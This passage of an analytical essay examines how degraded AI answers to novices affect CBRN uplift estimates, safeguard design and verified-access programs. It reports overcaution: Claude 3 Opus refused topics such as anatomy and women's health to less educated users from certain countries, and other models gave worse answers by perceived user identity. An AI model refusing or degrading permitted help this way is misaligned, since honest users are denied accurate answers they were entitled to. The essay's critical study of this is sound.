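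Existing policies and guidance contain versions of each. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, written largely by Amazon staff, includes a reliability criterion. The criterion is whether a model leads to success across users with a given frequency, so it concerns typical users. The paper compares six safety frameworks and finds an explicit reliability criterion for CBRN weapons only in Amazon's.

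The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, suggests that testing should account for misusers who adapt. Developers who sign it agree to get at least as much out of a model in testing as the relevant misusers could.

OpenAI aims to measure the full extent of a model's capabilities before release, and the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* likewise calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities. Degraded answers to novices don't affect the results of such tests, because the testers use whatever wording works best. When a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use, OpenAI similarly requires testers to overcome the difference or assume a conservative upper bound. That rule would also suit a model that answers novices worse.

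According to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, regulators and designers do not currently need a single unambiguous answer from uplift studies. If that is right, researchers could report all three figures. But developers have thresholds that a model either reaches or doesn't, so they have to choose which figure to compare with them.

### The case that the reduction is real

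Many would-be misusers probably won't try to get a better answer, since they may never suspect that one exists. A capable model that gives them mediocre answers is no more dangerous in their hands than a less capable model that answers equally well.

Small losses can also add up over a long project. If a person has a 90% chance of completing each of ten steps, the chance of completing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If worse answers reduce the chance at each step to 85%, the overall chance falls by more than two fifths, to about 20%.

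A five-point loss may be too much to assume for current models. In the browser experiment with GPT-6 Astra, attaching the user's profile lowered completion of information tasks by 2.7 points. A loss of that size at each step would still reduce the overall chance of success considerably, from 35% to 26%.

The calculation gives people only one attempt at each step. If they notice a failure and try again, with the same chance of success each time, most of the loss disappears:

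| Attempts per step | Ten-step success at 90% per attempt | Ten-step success at 85% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 20% |
| 2 | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | 99% | 97% |

Hong and colleagues gave their participants unlimited attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' computer-based trial, novices with models improved their scores over time on most tests, while the scores of novices without models stayed largely flat. People who keep working with a model can evidently recover some of what they miss at first.

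However, retrying helps only when the next attempt differs from the last. Suppose a model gives a novice wrong advice on 5% of steps and repeats it every time they ask, and the novice never finds another source. The novice would then finish a ten-step task only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), even with unlimited attempts. Something like this may have happened in the laboratory trial, where 27 of the 77 people with models used the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempt at cloning. Outside a study, attempts also take time and money, and may attract attention.

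The calculation also assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next. If instead anyone who can complete one step can complete them all, the ten steps act like a single step, and the loss is only five points, from 90% to 85%. The laboratory results suggest that reality is somewhere in between, with the same people tending to succeed repeatedly. In the control arm, 18% of participants succeeded at molecular cloning and 12% at virus production. If the two were unrelated, one or two of the 76 participants would have managed both, but five did. In the arm with models, about two people would have managed both by chance, and four did. These numbers are small, and part of the overlap comes from people who left early and so failed at most tasks.

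Degraded answers can also matter more when later steps depend on earlier ones. A wrong design at the start of the cloning task made all the later work useless, however well the person did it. One bad answer at that point could set the person back more than many slightly worse answers spread over the project.

Degraded answers seem likely to prevent some successes among people who don't adapt. But the drop from 35% to 20% probably overstates the effect for anyone who can recognize a failure and try again.

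### The case that it is only measured

The people most likely to adapt are the most persistent, and they may account for most of the danger. The European Commission's chapter lists "asymmetric impact", where a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm, among the features that can contribute to a systemic risk. Anthropic declines to guarantee that its safeguards will always meet its own recommended standard, partly because it faces "continually adaptive attackers".

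Some historical data suggest that harm is concentrated. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* cites a database of 387 plots in which someone apparently intended to release a chemical agent. Someone used an agent in 214 of them, and 11 resulted in 100 or more casualties. We would learn little about those 11 from an average over all 387 plots. But the figures do not show whether the people behind the 11 were unusually persistent, better funded or just lucky.

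The same paper shows why it is hard to correct a trial's results afterwards for persistence. Its graders could give a fairly high mark to a plan written in brief notes if they were fairly sure that the participant could have supplied the details, because a real attacker might have weeks or months. This adjusts for the participants' lack of time but not for better answers they never saw, because graders can't tell from a finished plan what the model would have told someone else.

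### Weighting by expected harm

A developer who needs a single figure can average the uplifts of the two groups. If w is the weight given to adapting actors, the average is

(1 − w) × 15 + w × 19.4

If adapting actors carry 20% of the weight, the result is 15.9 points. If they carry 90%, it is 19.0.

The weight should reflect how much harm each group could do, and not just how many people are in it. Expected extra harm depends on the number of people, how many serious attempts each makes, how much a model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, and how much damage a success would do. The uplift figures already cover the third of these, so the weight should combine the other three. With invented numbers:

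| | Do not adapt | Adapt |
|---|---|---|
| People | 900 | 100 |
| Serious attempts per person | 1 | 3 |
| Relative harm per success | 1 | 10 |
| Weight by headcount | 90% | 10% |
| Weight by potential harm | 23% | 77% |

The average uplift is 15.4 points when weighted by headcount and 18.4 when weighted by potential harm. A developer who used the headcount average would give the same weight to a person who quits after one evening as to someone who works for a year and could do thirty times as much damage.

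McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting the maximum score as well as the mean when a model is tested repeatedly, because even one dangerous answer could have serious consequences. The best participant in a human trial deserves similar attention, although one person's success may be luck.

Nobody knows the real weights, but the average must fall between 15 and 19.4 points whatever they are. If a developer's threshold is 10 or 25 points, the decision is therefore the same regardless of who adapts. If the threshold is 18, the result depends on whether adapting actors have more than about 68% of the weight.

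Persistence may also raise what people achieve without a model. Someone determined enough to experiment with a chatbot will probably search the internet more thoroughly too. If that person would complete 35 tasks with the internet alone and 50 with a model, their uplift is 15 points, the same as an ordinary novice's, even though they are more dangerous. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* similarly excludes people with more training from its trials, on the grounds that they could already plan or carry out an attack without a model. So the people who account for most of the danger do not necessarily account for most of the uplift. A trial meant to represent them needs equally persistent people in its control arm.

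### Errors in both directions

Luca Righetti, an organizer of the laboratory trial, cautioned in his February 2026 post for METR that such trials measure a model's maximum ability combined with the participants' ability to use it. Other people may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. He argues that trials cannot be the sole basis for assessing risk if they understate what models can do in the real world. Hong and colleagues similarly warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

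Righetti writes that researchers don't yet know whether such trials overstate or understate real effects, but that this one still points to a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

Benchmark scores on questions written by experts may instead overstate how much a model would help an untrained person. In the invented example, the model might answer 80 benchmark questions correctly. Subtracting the control arm's 25 completed tasks would suggest an uplift of 55 points for people who gain only 15.

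Hong and colleagues think that benchmarks may overstate the help to untrained novices and that their own trial may also understate what more proficient novices could achieve. A benchmark score is closer to the figure for a novice with full support, while an ordinary trial is closer to the figure for a typical novice. Neither directly measures the help to an actor who adapts, so researchers would need participants who have time, training and a reason to keep improving how they use the model.

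### Could worse answers count as a safeguard?

If degraded answers stop some misusers, a developer might be tempted to count the degradation as protection. Zhang and colleagues come close to suggesting this when they write that misleading answers to dangerous questions may deter people more than refusals do. A refusal is easy to recognize and may send a determined person elsewhere, while a plausible wrong answer can waste that person's effort and leave them more confident.

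Their trial offers some indirect support. Refusals did not seem to hold people back, since the notes of 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty with the safeguards, though this is weak evidence that they had none. Participants were also overconfident. When those with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

The trial did not compare refusals with misleading answers, so it cannot show which deters more. Many participants checked what the models wrote, and a false answer from one chatbot gives little protection if another gives the right one.

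Another difference is that Zhang and colleagues discuss misleading answers to dangerous requests, whereas answer degradation depends on who seems to be asking. A safeguard that responds to the request can cover both specialists and beginners, but degradation does nothing to stop specialists and may no longer work on beginners whose writing improves.

Degradation would also do badly on the criteria that developers apply to deliberate safeguards. Under the European Commission's chapter, developers should consider how far a safeguard works as planned, how far people have got around it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. Nobody planned answer degradation, and no published study measures how much it reduces misuse. A developer trying to improve ordinary answers could also remove it by accident with a brief instruction to answer objectively. In one test, such an instruction nearly eliminated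 the effect of irrelevant user descriptions on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that their restrictions are difficult to circumvent reliably. Developers would struggle to make that case for worse answers to novices, because the effect might depend on how users spell. A refusal or a blocked exchange can also alert the developer to a suspicious user, which a slightly worse answer does not do.

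### The cost to honest users

Nearly everyone who gets a degraded answer is honest. If one person in a million would attempt an attack, as in the earlier calculation, then 999,999 honest people get degraded answers for each would-be attacker who does.

The experiments by Poole-Dayan and colleagues show how badly such a filter can work. Claude 3 Opus refused to discuss certain topics with less educated users from Iran or Russia. The topics included weapons, drugs and nuclear power, where refusals may look like caution about misuse, but also anatomy, women's health, Judaism and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The model answered the same questions for other users, so its refusals depended on who was asking rather than on how dangerous the question was.

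The effect may be much smaller in newer models, but it would still be unfair wherever it persists. Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that false information would reach the people least able to recognize it, who may also rely on chatbots the most. They also worry about features that store a user's details across conversations, because a model could then treat someone differently long after a single revealing message.

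The European code gives developers a reason to fix the problem because it lists discriminatory bias and unreliable performance among the possible sources of systemic risk. It also encourages safeguards precise enough to reduce biological risk without unduly limiting useful biomedical work. Giving worse answers to everyone with little schooling or poor English is a very imprecise safeguard.

A fix could nevertheless raise novice uplift. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer everyone as well as it answers experts. In the invented example, people who don't adapt would go from 15 points to 19.4, while adapting actors would stay at 19.4 because they already had the better answers. The effect on the average depends on the weights:

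| Weight of adapting actors | Average before the fix | Average after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.9 | 19.4 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 19.0 | 19.4 | 0.4 |

Removing the bias against novices reduces safety very little if most of the danger comes from actors who adapt to it. If those actors account for only a little of the danger, safety falls further, and a developer should repeat its novice tests after removing the bias. Even then, restricting hazardous material for every unverified user and answering ordinary questions equally well for all of them would be better than leaving the bias in place.

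### Access by verified identity

Some specialists have good reasons to ask about hazardous biology, so applying the same rule to everyone will hinder legitimate work. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. It offers selected institutions a less restricted service after considering their governance and safety, including biosafety and security controls. Anthropic also exempts some trusted users from the classifiers that block dangerous exchanges.

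Verification gives providers evidence about a user, so they don't have to guess. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply. Their research must fit their institution's mission, and they may use the service only for approved purposes. The institution must name someone to monitor insider threats, and it must report any suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours.

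Anyone can claim to be a virologist in one sentence, but finding an institution that will confirm the claim and accept legal responsibility for how they use the model is much harder. Verification can also be fairer to people whose writing gives the wrong impression, because a qualified scientist with poor English can get access. It should still keep out impostors who write fluently.

However, verification can unfairly exclude researchers with a legitimate need who work independently or at small institutions without the required staff and controls. It also doesn't help an ordinary user with little schooling who wants a correct answer about their own health. That person should not need a credential, so the developer still has to fix the general service.

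A verified identity does not prove good intent either. The case of the anthrax letters suggests that someone with an excellent affiliation can be dangerous, which is presumably why OpenAI asks institutions for controls on insiders. Verified users may have expert knowledge, institutional support and a less restricted model, so a trial of unsupported novices is a poor guide to the risk they pose. Before giving more people access to such a model, a developer needs to know what users with that training and support could do with it.
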